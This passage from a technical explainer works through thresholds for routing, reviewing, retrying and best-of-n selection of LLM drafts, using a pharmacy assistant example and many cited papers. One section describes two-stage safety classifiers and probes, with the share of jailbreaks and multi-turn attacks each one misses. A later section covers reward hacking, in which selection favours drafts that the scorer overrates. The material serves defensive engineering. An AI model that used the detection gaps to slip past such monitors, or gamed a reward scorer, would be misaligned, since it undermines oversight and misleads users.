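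## Route uncertain cases to review, a stronger model or another attempt

So far, the pharmacy's system has had two options: show a draft or refuse it. It could also ask a pharmacist to check the draft, pass it to a more capable model, or have the assistant write another one. The system calculates the value of each action at the draft's q and chooses the action with the highest value.

### Adding human review

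If an action has value u₁ when the draft is acceptable and u₀ when it isn't, its expected value is q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₀, where q is the probability that the draft is acceptable. Plotted against q, this is a straight line. Gans shows that the best policy chooses the action whose line is highest at each q. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each action is best over a single interval of q, if at all.

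Suppose a pharmacist can review a draft at a cost of 0.2 and never makes a mistake. She sends the good drafts and stops the bad ones, so the three payoffs are:

- refuse: 0
- review: q − 0.2
- show: 50q − 49

Review is better than refusing when q is above 0.2. Showing the output is better than review when 50q − 49 > q − 0.2, which means q must exceed 48.8/49, or about 0.996. The system should therefore refuse when q is below 0.2, ask for review when q is between 0.2 and 0.996, and show the output when q is above 0.996.

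| Score q | Drafts | Best payoff without review | Payoff with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 7,000 | 0.95 (show) | 0.799 | −0.151 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 0.50 (show) | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 0 (refuse) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0 (refuse) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0 (refuse) | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In the example with 10,000 drafts, 2,900 go to review and the total payoff rises from 7,650 to 8,780. Customers see 7 bad answers instead of 27, and 10 good drafts go unsent instead of 740.

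For a review cost of r, the limits are r and 1 − r/49. They get closer as r rises and meet at 0.98 when r is 0.98. If r is higher than that, no draft is worth reviewing, and the original threshold of 0.98 applies again.

This is a version of Chow's rule, which Chow worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 for a classifier that may decline to answer. A wrong answer costs 1, declining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. Saying "acceptable" then has an expected cost of 1 − q, and saying "unacceptable" has an expected cost of q. Declining is cheapest when c is lower than both, so the classifier declines when

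c < q < 1 − c.

This interval is empty unless c is below one half. With c = 0.2, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The pharmacy's upper limit is much higher, at 1 − c/49 instead of 1 − c, because the loss from showing a bad draft is 49 instead of 1.

As with a single threshold, the scorer only has to put each draft in the right interval, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for Chow's rule. The pharmacy's scorer therefore has to be accurate around 0.2 and 0.996. Accuracy matters far more at 0.996, because the payoff gap between the two competing actions grows 49 times as fast with distance from that limit. Putting a draft on the wrong side of the limit by 0.003 loses about 0.15 units at 0.996 and 0.003 units at 0.2.

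*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a language model that the team can't change. The system can only accept or reject an output, and it should accept when q is above 1 − c. The pharmacy's original threshold of 0.98 has this form, with c = 1/50.

Unlike the separated design, Mohri and colleagues build the cost c into the loss used to train their rejector. On a task of rewriting sentences so that they make sense out of context, their method accepted about 25 percent more outputs than the baselines when the target was to halve the error rate. This is some evidence for including costs in the loss when c is fixed.

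### When reviewers make mistakes or run out of time

Suppose the pharmacist wrongly stops 5 percent of good drafts and lets through 10 percent of bad ones. Review is then worth

0.95q − 0.1 × 49 × (1 − q) − 0.2 = 5.85q − 5.1.

The interval for review shrinks to between about 0.87 and 0.994. It no longer includes the drafts at 0.50, because half of them are bad and one in ten of those would reach a customer. With the new limits, the total payoff is about 8,150. If the team kept the limits meant for a perfect reviewer and still sent the drafts at 0.50 to review, the payoff would be about 7,710, hardly better than with no reviewer.

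The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of draft. She probably makes more on the drafts sent to her, since people disagree most about the cases where classifiers' predictions are also uncertain. The team should therefore measure her error rates on drafts from the review queue, for example by mixing in some drafts whose correct label it already knows.

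If the perfect reviewer has time for only 1,000 drafts, she should take those with the largest gain in the table, which are all 700 at 0.90, all 200 at 0.50 and 100 of those at 0.99. The payoff is then 8,229. Review helps most at a q of 0.98, where showing and refusing are equally good, and not at 0.5, where the scorer is least sure of the label. The gain falls 49 times as fast above 0.98 as below it, so reviewing a draft at 0.50 gains about as much as reviewing one at 0.99.

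A limit on review capacity has the same effect as a higher price per review. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of cases a system passes on leads to the same rule as some cost per case. Here that cost is 0.49, at which the pharmacy would do equally well to review a draft scored 0.99 or show it. The extra 0.29 is what one more review would be worth, so the pharmacy should pay for more of the pharmacist's time if the added cost per review is less than that.

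Delay also makes review less valuable. If an answer loses half its value while it waits in the queue, review is worth only 0.5q − 0.2, and the system should immediately show every draft that scores above about 0.986. Only the 900 drafts that score 0.90 or 0.50 still go to review, and the payoff is 7,835.

A team that has limits on error rates instead of a price for review can choose both thresholds by testing pairs on labelled data. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example in the Python library MAPIE, does this with a cap on the share of cases left undecided.

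### What a second model adds

Human review is expensive, so many systems try a stronger model first. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes routing, where the system picks a model for each query in advance, from cascading, where a cheap model answers first and the system calls a more expensive one only if that answer looks unreliable. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) combines the two by choosing the most promising model at every step, and finds that how well this works depends critically on how well the system estimates quality.

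A cascade can also consist of scorers. A fast scorer rates every draft and passes some of them to a slower, more accurate one. It should pass on the drafts where a second score is likely to improve the decision, which are not always the ones whose first scores are most uncertain.

Suppose the smaller scorer gives 0.90 to two groups of drafts. The first group contains long drafts that the larger scorer can process properly. It gives 0.999 to nine in ten of them and 0.009 to the rest. The system then shows the high-scoring drafts, which is worth 0.855 per draft in the group. In the second group, the answer depends on medication that the customer hasn't mentioned, so the larger scorer also returns 0.90 and the system still refuses. If each call to the larger scorer reduces the value by 0.05, calling it gains 0.805 per draft in the first group and loses 0.05 per draft in the second, even though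 the smaller scorer gave both groups the same score.

The first-stage score q limits the gain from a second stage, since even a perfect one can't add more than q − max(0, 50q − 49). This limit is 0.90 for a draft scored 0.90 and 0.049 for one scored 0.999, so if each use of the second stage deducts 0.05, the system should never send it a draft from the top row.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for classifiers. The system should call the second model when its probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. Confidence in the first model is enough if it puts cases in the same order as this difference, for example when the second model is equally reliable on everything. They describe three situations in which it can fail:

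- The second model is a specialist, and the uncertain cases lie outside its speciality.
- The labels are noisy, so neither model can predict them.
- The live data differ from the training data, and the first model's confidence is no longer accurate.

A second model can also make answers worse. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of escalating a case as the chance that the second model corrects a wrong answer minus the chance that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the system can make k calls, expected accuracy is highest when it escalates the k cases with the largest difference, because swapping an escalated case for one with a larger difference can't lower expected accuracy. A router that predicts only the first model's errors uses calls on questions that both models get wrong.

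Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measures how much this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of questions that the two models answer correctly. Let A₁ be the AUC with which the first model's confidence predicts its own correctness, and A₂ the AUC with which the same confidence predicts the second model's. Averaged over all escalation rates, the advantage in accuracy over escalating at random is

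p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the first model is right 70 percent of the time, the second is right 85 percent of the time, and A₁ is 0.80. If the first model's confidence carries no information about whether the second model is right, A₂ is 0.5 and the advantage is 6.3 percentage points. If that confidence mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, A₂ might also be 0.80, which would reduce the advantage to 2.5 points. Improving the first model's AUC therefore doesn't always improve the cascade.

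Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of deciding when to escalate. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score had an AUC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness. The benefit disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty shared across models, even at the same AUC.

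Bouchard also tested what a router should predict by training two predictors on the same embeddings, one to predict whether the current model was right and the other to predict how much the next model would improve on it.

| Gain over the best single model, in points | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict improvement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.27 | 7.20 |
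| MATH (mathematics) | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting improvement was clearly better on four of the five. But it needs both models' answers to the same training questions. And on MMLU and SimpleQA, the average of the first model's token-level uncertainty did better than either predictor. A team could reasonably start with that average and train a predictor of improvement once it has logged enough paired answers.

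The savings can be modest. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small classifier uses a model's activations to predict, before the model answers, whether it will succeed. Sending the doubtful mathematics problems to a larger model matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2 percent at 17 percent lower cost. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) predicts that, above some price per error, sending every query straight to the larger model is better than using a cascade. It also found that Llama 3.1 405B made a better first stage than its accuracy would suggest, because it was good at checking its answers.

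The threshold at each stage also affects the whole system's error rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that routing rules alone don't test whether each stage stays within its share of an error limit.

### Two-stage safety classifiers

Safety filters are a good use for cascades because nearly all traffic is harmless and easy to recognise.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Anthropic replaced them with an exchange classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, which made attacks harder to hide but cost 50 percent more to run. Anthropic then added a classifier about a third of the size to screen exchanges first, and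 sent only those it flagged to the exchange classifier.

When the small first-stage classifier flags an exchange, the exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable. Misses are more serious because an exchange that passes the first stage never reaches the second. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second stage.

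This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a factor of 3 came from a more efficient second-stage classifier. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of the remaining compute, because it ran on all traffic at a third of the second stage's compute per exchange, while the second stage ran on only a tenth of traffic. Escalating fewer cases would have saved little, so Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the chat model has already computed. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic. The new system uses roughly 8 times less compute than the previous two-stage system and about 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

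| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal figures include justified refusals, so the final system needlessly refuses at most 5 in 10,000 queries (0.05 percent). This figure comes from a month in which the filter ran alongside live traffic, and it is far below the 1 percent that many papers use as a target.

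Cunningham and colleagues also call the final system the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that the system saves compute. Even if its true vulnerability rate were the same as the earlier cascade's, there would be about an even chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

For escalated exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the two stages' log-odds, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores did. This fits the theory of cascades, in which a second stage helps most when its errors differ from the first stage's.

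*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe missed 2.4 percent of known jailbreaks and 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 8.7 percent of the jailbreaks and 14 percent of the multi-turn attacks. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to the language model.

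Sending about 8 percent of cases from the probe to a language model gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and a cascade with Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond the best rate, sending more cases raised the error because the language model's verdict replaced the probe's on cases that the probe classified more accurately. The best deferral rate is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the cost curves were traced on the test data.

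Cascades save less when the first stage is weak. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. When the small guard had to be 95 percent confident to decide alone, it sent 43 percent of prompts and 35 percent of responses to the large guard, and the F1 scores were 77.4 for prompts and 65.0 for responses. Requiring 99 percent confidence raised the scores to 81.1 and 70.2, but the large guard then had to check 62 percent of prompts and 58 percent of responses.

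The escalation interval has to surround the threshold the system uses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks at a harm probability of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side escalates only borderline cases, but a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, which includes most harmless traffic. For the pharmacy, an interval from 0.35 to 0.65 would escalate only the 200 drafts at 0.50 and miss the 2,700 at 0.90 and 0.99. Equal margins around 0.98 would also be wrong, because the review interval runs from 0.2 to 0.996.

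### Treating another attempt as a search

The assistant can also discard a draft and write another. Suppose an attempt costs k, which covers computing and the customer's wait, and that the scores of new drafts follow this pattern:

| Score q | Chance | Payoff from the better of showing and refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.985 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

A draft that scores 0.985 is above the threshold of 0.98, so showing it is better than refusing. But the next draft has an even chance of being worth 0.95.

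Economists call this kind of search Pandora's box, after a problem that Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box holds an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the searcher keeps the best prize found. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply it to language models by treating each generation as a box. The searcher should stop once a prize reaches the value v at which the expected excess of the next prize over v just equals the cost of opening it:

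E[max(0, payoff − v)] = k.

With k = 0.05, only drafts at 0.999 are worth more than v, so 0.5 × (0.95 − v) = 0.05 and v = 0.85. Setting 50q − 49 = 0.85 gives an acceptance threshold of q = 0.997, so the system should retry a draft at 0.985. It then needs two attempts on average and earns 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 per question, compared with 0.625 if it accepted everything above 0.98.

With k = 0.4, both of the better scores exceed v:

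0.5 × (0.95 − v) + 0.3 × (0.25 − v) = 0.4.

This gives v = 0.1875 and a threshold of about 0.984, so the system should accept the draft at 0.985. It switches from trying again to accepting this draft at k = 0.35. Above k = 0.55, the first draft costs more than it is worth on average, and the pharmacy would be better off not offering the service.

Retrying is a horizontal line at height v on the earlier graph, because the quality of the discarded draft doesn't affect the next one. It replaces refusing, which had a height of zero, and raises the threshold for showing a draft to (49 + v)/50. If the perfect reviewer is also available, she is unnecessary when another attempt is worth 0.85, since review is worth at most 0.8. At k = 0.4 the system uses all three actions. It shows drafts with a 0.999 probability of being acceptable, sends those at 0.985 to review and retries those at 0.5.

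All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that their scores follow the same known distribution for every question. Separate samples from a model may be independent for a given question, but the distribution usually differs between questions. Suppose a fifth of customers leave out a detail the assistant needs, and every draft for them scores 0.5. Drafts for the other questions score 0.999 five times in eight and 0.985 three times in eight. First-draft scores overall then have exactly the mix in the table, but with k = 0.05 the rule would keep redrafting forever for that fifth of customers. The system should stop retrying after the first 0.5 and either ask for the missing detail or refuse. If it refuses, it earns an average of about 0.69 per question, not 0.85. Capping the number of attempts is sensible in any case, particularly because each retry adds another chance that the scorer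 will overrate a bad draft.

Kalayci and colleagues deal with unknown patterns by learning v separately for each prompt. After each attempt, their algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate of v from the rewards so far, and it stops when the best reward exceeds that estimate. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the ideal policy when rewards follow an exponential distribution. The scale of their reward models changes from prompt to prompt, so they first convert each reward into a value relative to the 99th percentile for that prompt. Calibrated acceptability scores don't need this step. On two sets of prompts, their method matched the average reward of best-of-n sampling with 15 to 35 percent fewer generations.

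The same theory applies to choosing which model to try first. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, each box has its own v, which depends only on that box's cost and possible prizes. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of v and stop when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining v.

Suppose the pharmacy can make one attempt with the assistant at a cost of 0.05 and one with a larger model at a cost of 0.2. The larger model's draft scores 0.999 nine times in ten and 0.5 otherwise. If the system could use only one model, it should choose the larger one, which earns 0.655 after costs, compared with 0.50 for the assistant. But when it can use both, it should start with the assistant, because v is 0.85 for the assistant and about 0.73 for the larger model. The system shows the assistant's draft if it scores 0.999 and calls the larger model if it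 scores 0.985 or 0.5. This earns 0.76 per question, compared with about 0.71 when the system starts with the larger model.

The ordering again assumes that the models' scores are independent, but Bouchard's results on shared difficulty suggest they may not be. Scoring may also be expensive. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) treats estimating a model's value as opening a box at a cost, and considers a version in which the system may choose a model without estimating its value first. For the pharmacy, that would mean sending some drafts unscored, which makes sense only for questions where the average draft is already above the threshold and a score would rarely change the decision.

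## Select the best of several candidates

In best-of-n, the pharmacy's assistant writes n candidate answers to the same question, the scorer rates each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, so the customer waits about as long as for a single answer. Retrying until a candidate passes a threshold usually takes fewer candidates, but the system has to generate them one after another.

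### The ranking picks the winner, and calibration decides whether to show it

The winning draft depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt. Halving every score, or adding 2 to the log-odds of every draft for one prompt, doesn't change the winner. The team can therefore use a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the winner, even though its scores have no common zero across prompts.

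The best of several drafts may still not be good enough to use. If four drafts have true probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 of being acceptable, best-of-four correctly picks the last one, but the pharmacy should still refuse it because 0.90 is below the threshold of 0.98. The system therefore has to compare the winner's score with the threshold, which requires a calibrated score.

Picking the highest q is also right only if all failures are equally serious. When some are worse than others, as with the rude and dangerous drafts earlier, the system should score each kind of failure separately and pick the draft with the highest expected payoff.

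### A calibrated scorer can overstate the winner

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant's drafts are acceptable 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 30 percent of the time on hard ones. For both kinds of question, the scorer returns "high" for 80 percent of acceptable drafts and 20 percent of unacceptable ones. Of all single drafts, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48 are "high" and acceptable, and 0.08 are "high" but unacceptable. A "high" draft is therefore acceptable with probability 0.48/0.56 = 0.857, which is the number a calibrated scorer reports.

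Now the assistant writes n drafts per question, and the system picks one of the "high" ones at random, if there are any.

| Drafts per question | Questions with a "high" winner | Share of those winners from hard questions | Probability that a "high" winner is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 34% | 0.857 |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.837 |
| 4 | 92% | 46% | 0.816 |
| 8 | 99% | 49% | 0.804 |

A single draft gets a "high" rating 74 percent of the time on an easy question and 38 percent on a hard one. With eight drafts, almost every question, easy or hard, produces at least one "high", so nearly half of the selected drafts come from hard questions, up from a third with single drafts. The scorer still assigns these drafts 0.857, which is about five percentage points too high.

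An error of that size can change whether an answer should be shown. If a bad answer does 5 units of damage, the threshold for showing an answer is 5/6, or about 0.833. Showing a single "high" draft then gains 0.14 units on average, while showing a "high" winner from eight drafts loses about 0.175.

Selection does not affect calibration among questions of the same difficulty. A "high" draft for a hard question is acceptable with probability 0.63 whether it was the only draft or one of eight, because once we know how hard the question is, the other drafts' scores give no further information about this one. The miscalibration arises because the scorer averages over questions of different difficulty, and best-of-n changes the proportions of easy and hard questions among drafts with the same score. A scorer calibrated separately for easy and hard questions would stay calibrated after selection,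 provided the drafts for each question are independent.

The losing drafts also indicate how hard the question is. If six of the eight drafts are "high", the question is probably easy, and the winner is acceptable with probability 0.94. If only two are "high", the probability is 0.64. A system that already scores all eight drafts can use this count without extra scoring.

The team has to check calibration on the outputs that the system selects. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this with a "best-of-N ECE" and a matching Brier score, which use only the winning answer to each question and its score. The pharmacy team would run the selection as in live use, with the same language model and the same n, and label the winners. With 500 labelled winners, the standard error is about 0.018, small enough to distinguish 0.804 from 0.857. A correction fitted on those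 winners applies only to that n.

### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Two rates describe how a scorer with a fixed threshold treats drafts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of acceptable drafts that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unacceptable drafts that it accepts. If a fraction p of the drafts for a question are acceptable, any one draft is accepted and acceptable with probability p × TPR, and accepted but unacceptable with probability (1 − p) × FPR. If the system retries until it accepts a draft, the answer it returns is acceptable with probability

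p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. For the hard questions it gives 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, so 37 percent of the answers are bad no matter how many attempts the system is allowed.

If the system is limited to n attempts, it sometimes accepts none of the drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact probability of returning an acceptable answer as the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the probability of accepting any one draft. The table applies this formula to the hard questions, where s is 0.38.

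| Attempts allowed | At least one draft is acceptable | System returns an acceptable answer | System returns a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

When papers show large gains from repeated sampling, they often report coverage, the first column of probabilities. Coverage can be much higher than actual success. In data that Iyengar reanalyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. Coverage reached 98 percent, but the most common answer was right only about 43 percent of the time.

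To raise the ceiling, the team has to lower FPR relative to TPR. At the pharmacy's threshold of 0.98, the scorer for a hard question has to be at least 114 times as likely to accept an acceptable draft as an unacceptable one, compared with 4 times in the example.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how far resampling can raise accuracy on programming tasks. They used the original unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, and much larger test suites to determine whether a program was really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger suite. For several weak models, even unlimited attempts would give a lower accuracy than one attempt by GPT-4o.

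They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for faulty programs, the best number was zero. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

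The easy and hard questions behave in the same way. If the scorer can't tell them apart, the best limit is four attempts when a bad answer does 2 units of damage and one attempt when it does 4. At the pharmacy's 49 units, the system should show nothing, because even a "high" draft for an easy question is acceptable only 97 percent of the time.

Iyengar presents a later result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, and the two results can be consistent because they use different rates. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. On HumanEval, Iyengar's rate was higher for stronger models, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, but the share of its passing programs that are wrong can still be lower because it makes fewer mistakes.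 At these rates, if the weaker model were right 10 percent of the time and the stronger one 85 percent, and every correct program passed, about 12 percent of the weaker model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 5 percent of the stronger one's.

### Results at small n don't predict results at large n

A pilot with two or four drafts per question reveals little about what happens with a hundred. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain why with the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to loose. For one question, going from one draft to best-of-two raises accuracy by

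p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1),

so the first gain depends only on p and the AUC. At very large n, only the steepness of the curve at its strictest end matters, because the winner then almost always comes from the very top of the scores.

The scorer in the example has an AUC of 0.80. Another scorer, which returns "high" for only 60 percent of acceptable drafts but never for an unacceptable one, has the same AUC.

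| Accuracy on hard questions | TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2 | TPR 0.6, FPR 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best of two | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Best of eight | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited drafts | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on the GSM8K and MATH500 sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few problems, estimated each verifier's ROC curve, and predicted the accuracy of best-of-n and retrying. The predictions closely matched the simulated results. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few drafts, and differed clearly only as the number of drafts grew.

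They also prove that, for the same average number of drafts, retrying until acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-n, provided a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. Retrying is more efficient because it stops at the first accepted draft, whereas best-of-n always writes all n. As the number of drafts grows, both methods approach the same accuracy. On the full test sets, retrying did better at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones.

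### More judges and stricter thresholds

Using a majority vote among several model judges to lower FPR raises the ceiling only if FPR falls relative to TPR. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing one randomly chosen judge with the majority vote from nine calls to randomly chosen judges.

| | MATH-500, one call | MATH-500, nine calls | GPQA, change from one call to nine |
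|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% | × 1.07 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% | × 0.75 |

On MATH-500, the majority accepted more wrong answers because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. The extra calls barely changed final accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

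Iyengar also tried to predict the GPQA gains from a small labelled pilot. With one average TPR and FPR for all questions, the predicted gain with 64 candidates was 10.0 points, about twice the true figure. With separate rates for each question, it was 4.6 points. Judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and the averages hid this variation, much as a single calibrated score hides the difference between easy and hard questions.

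The best threshold depends on how many attempts the system has. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a coding agent fixed 32.5 percent of bugs in one attempt. Discarding patches that a model judge scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Wrong patches carry no penalty in these figures, so the pharmacy shouldn't copy the lenient settings.

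A threshold may also need to change with the language model. Iyengar compared wrong answers by two Llama models on MATH-500, using 19 reward models, each with one fixed threshold for both Llamas. With 16 of the 19 reward models, the larger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's. When each Llama had its own threshold, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, no more than expected by chance.

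### Larger n finds drafts that the scorer overrates

So far, extra drafts have never made the answer to any one question less likely to be acceptable. But they can if the scorer badly overrates a few rare outputs, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose half the drafts for a question are acceptable. One draft in 1,000 is wrong but scores above all the others because it quotes an invented medical guideline in a format that the scorer rates highly. The scorer ranks every acceptable draft above the remaining bad ones, so the AUC for this question is 0.998.

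| Drafts | Probability that the winner is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

A draft with this flaw appears in less than 1 percent of cases when there are eight drafts to choose from, and in 63 percent when there are 1,000. It is selected whenever it appears. A test on random drafts would probably miss the problem because so few drafts have the flaw.

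Dorner and colleagues prove that, when each answer is either right or wrong, more drafts can reduce accuracy on a question only if the ROC curve for that question is not concave. This happens when, somewhere in the range of scores, a higher score goes with a lower chance of being correct. The invented guidelines have this effect at the top of the range.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic account. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one "gold" reward model as the true standard and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. As they selected harder on the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. For best-of-n it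 is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 at n = 8 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as its square root, the gold score for best-of-n followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a worse proxy, with a larger β, calls for a smaller n.

More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) connects the decline to the data used to train the proxy, and derives a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for another method of shifting the generator's outputs towards high scores.

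Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, even if the scorer has a small average error on the generator's ordinary outputs. They also show that no method of selection can fully compensate for a poor scorer. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error, and let C measure how rarely the generator produces the best responses. If it writes the best response one time in 16, C is 16. In the worst case, any method falls short of the best response by at least

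¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale where an acceptable answer is worth 1. Rare good answers are hard to select because the average error can be small overall but large on those answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that the shortfall depends jointly on the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve.

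Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises making any response much more likely than it was under the original generator. It applies the penalty through a form of rejection sampling, without retraining. If the penalty amounted to a limit of ten times the original probability, invented guidelines could make up at most 1 percent of the answers, however many drafts the system wrote. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. The team has to choose the strength of the penalty, just as it has to choose n for best-of-n.

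If a pharmacy writes only four or eight drafts per question, that small n is probably enough protection against very rare flaws. More common flaws will show up in the labelled winners it needs for calibration. If overrated drafts keep winning, the team can address the cause directly by adding them to the training data with correct labels.

### Training the generator on the score

Instead of selecting among drafts, developers can train the assistant so that its first draft is more likely to score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a reward model on people's preferences, then adjusting the language model so that its outputs receive a high reward while it stays close to the original model. Gans treats RLHF as another way of building preferences into a model, in this case the generator instead of the scorer.

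If π₀(z) is the original probability of writing draft z and r(z) is its reward, the ideal result of training is

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ).

Each draft's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The parameter λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A large λ leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, while a very small λ makes the model almost always write the draft with the highest reward.

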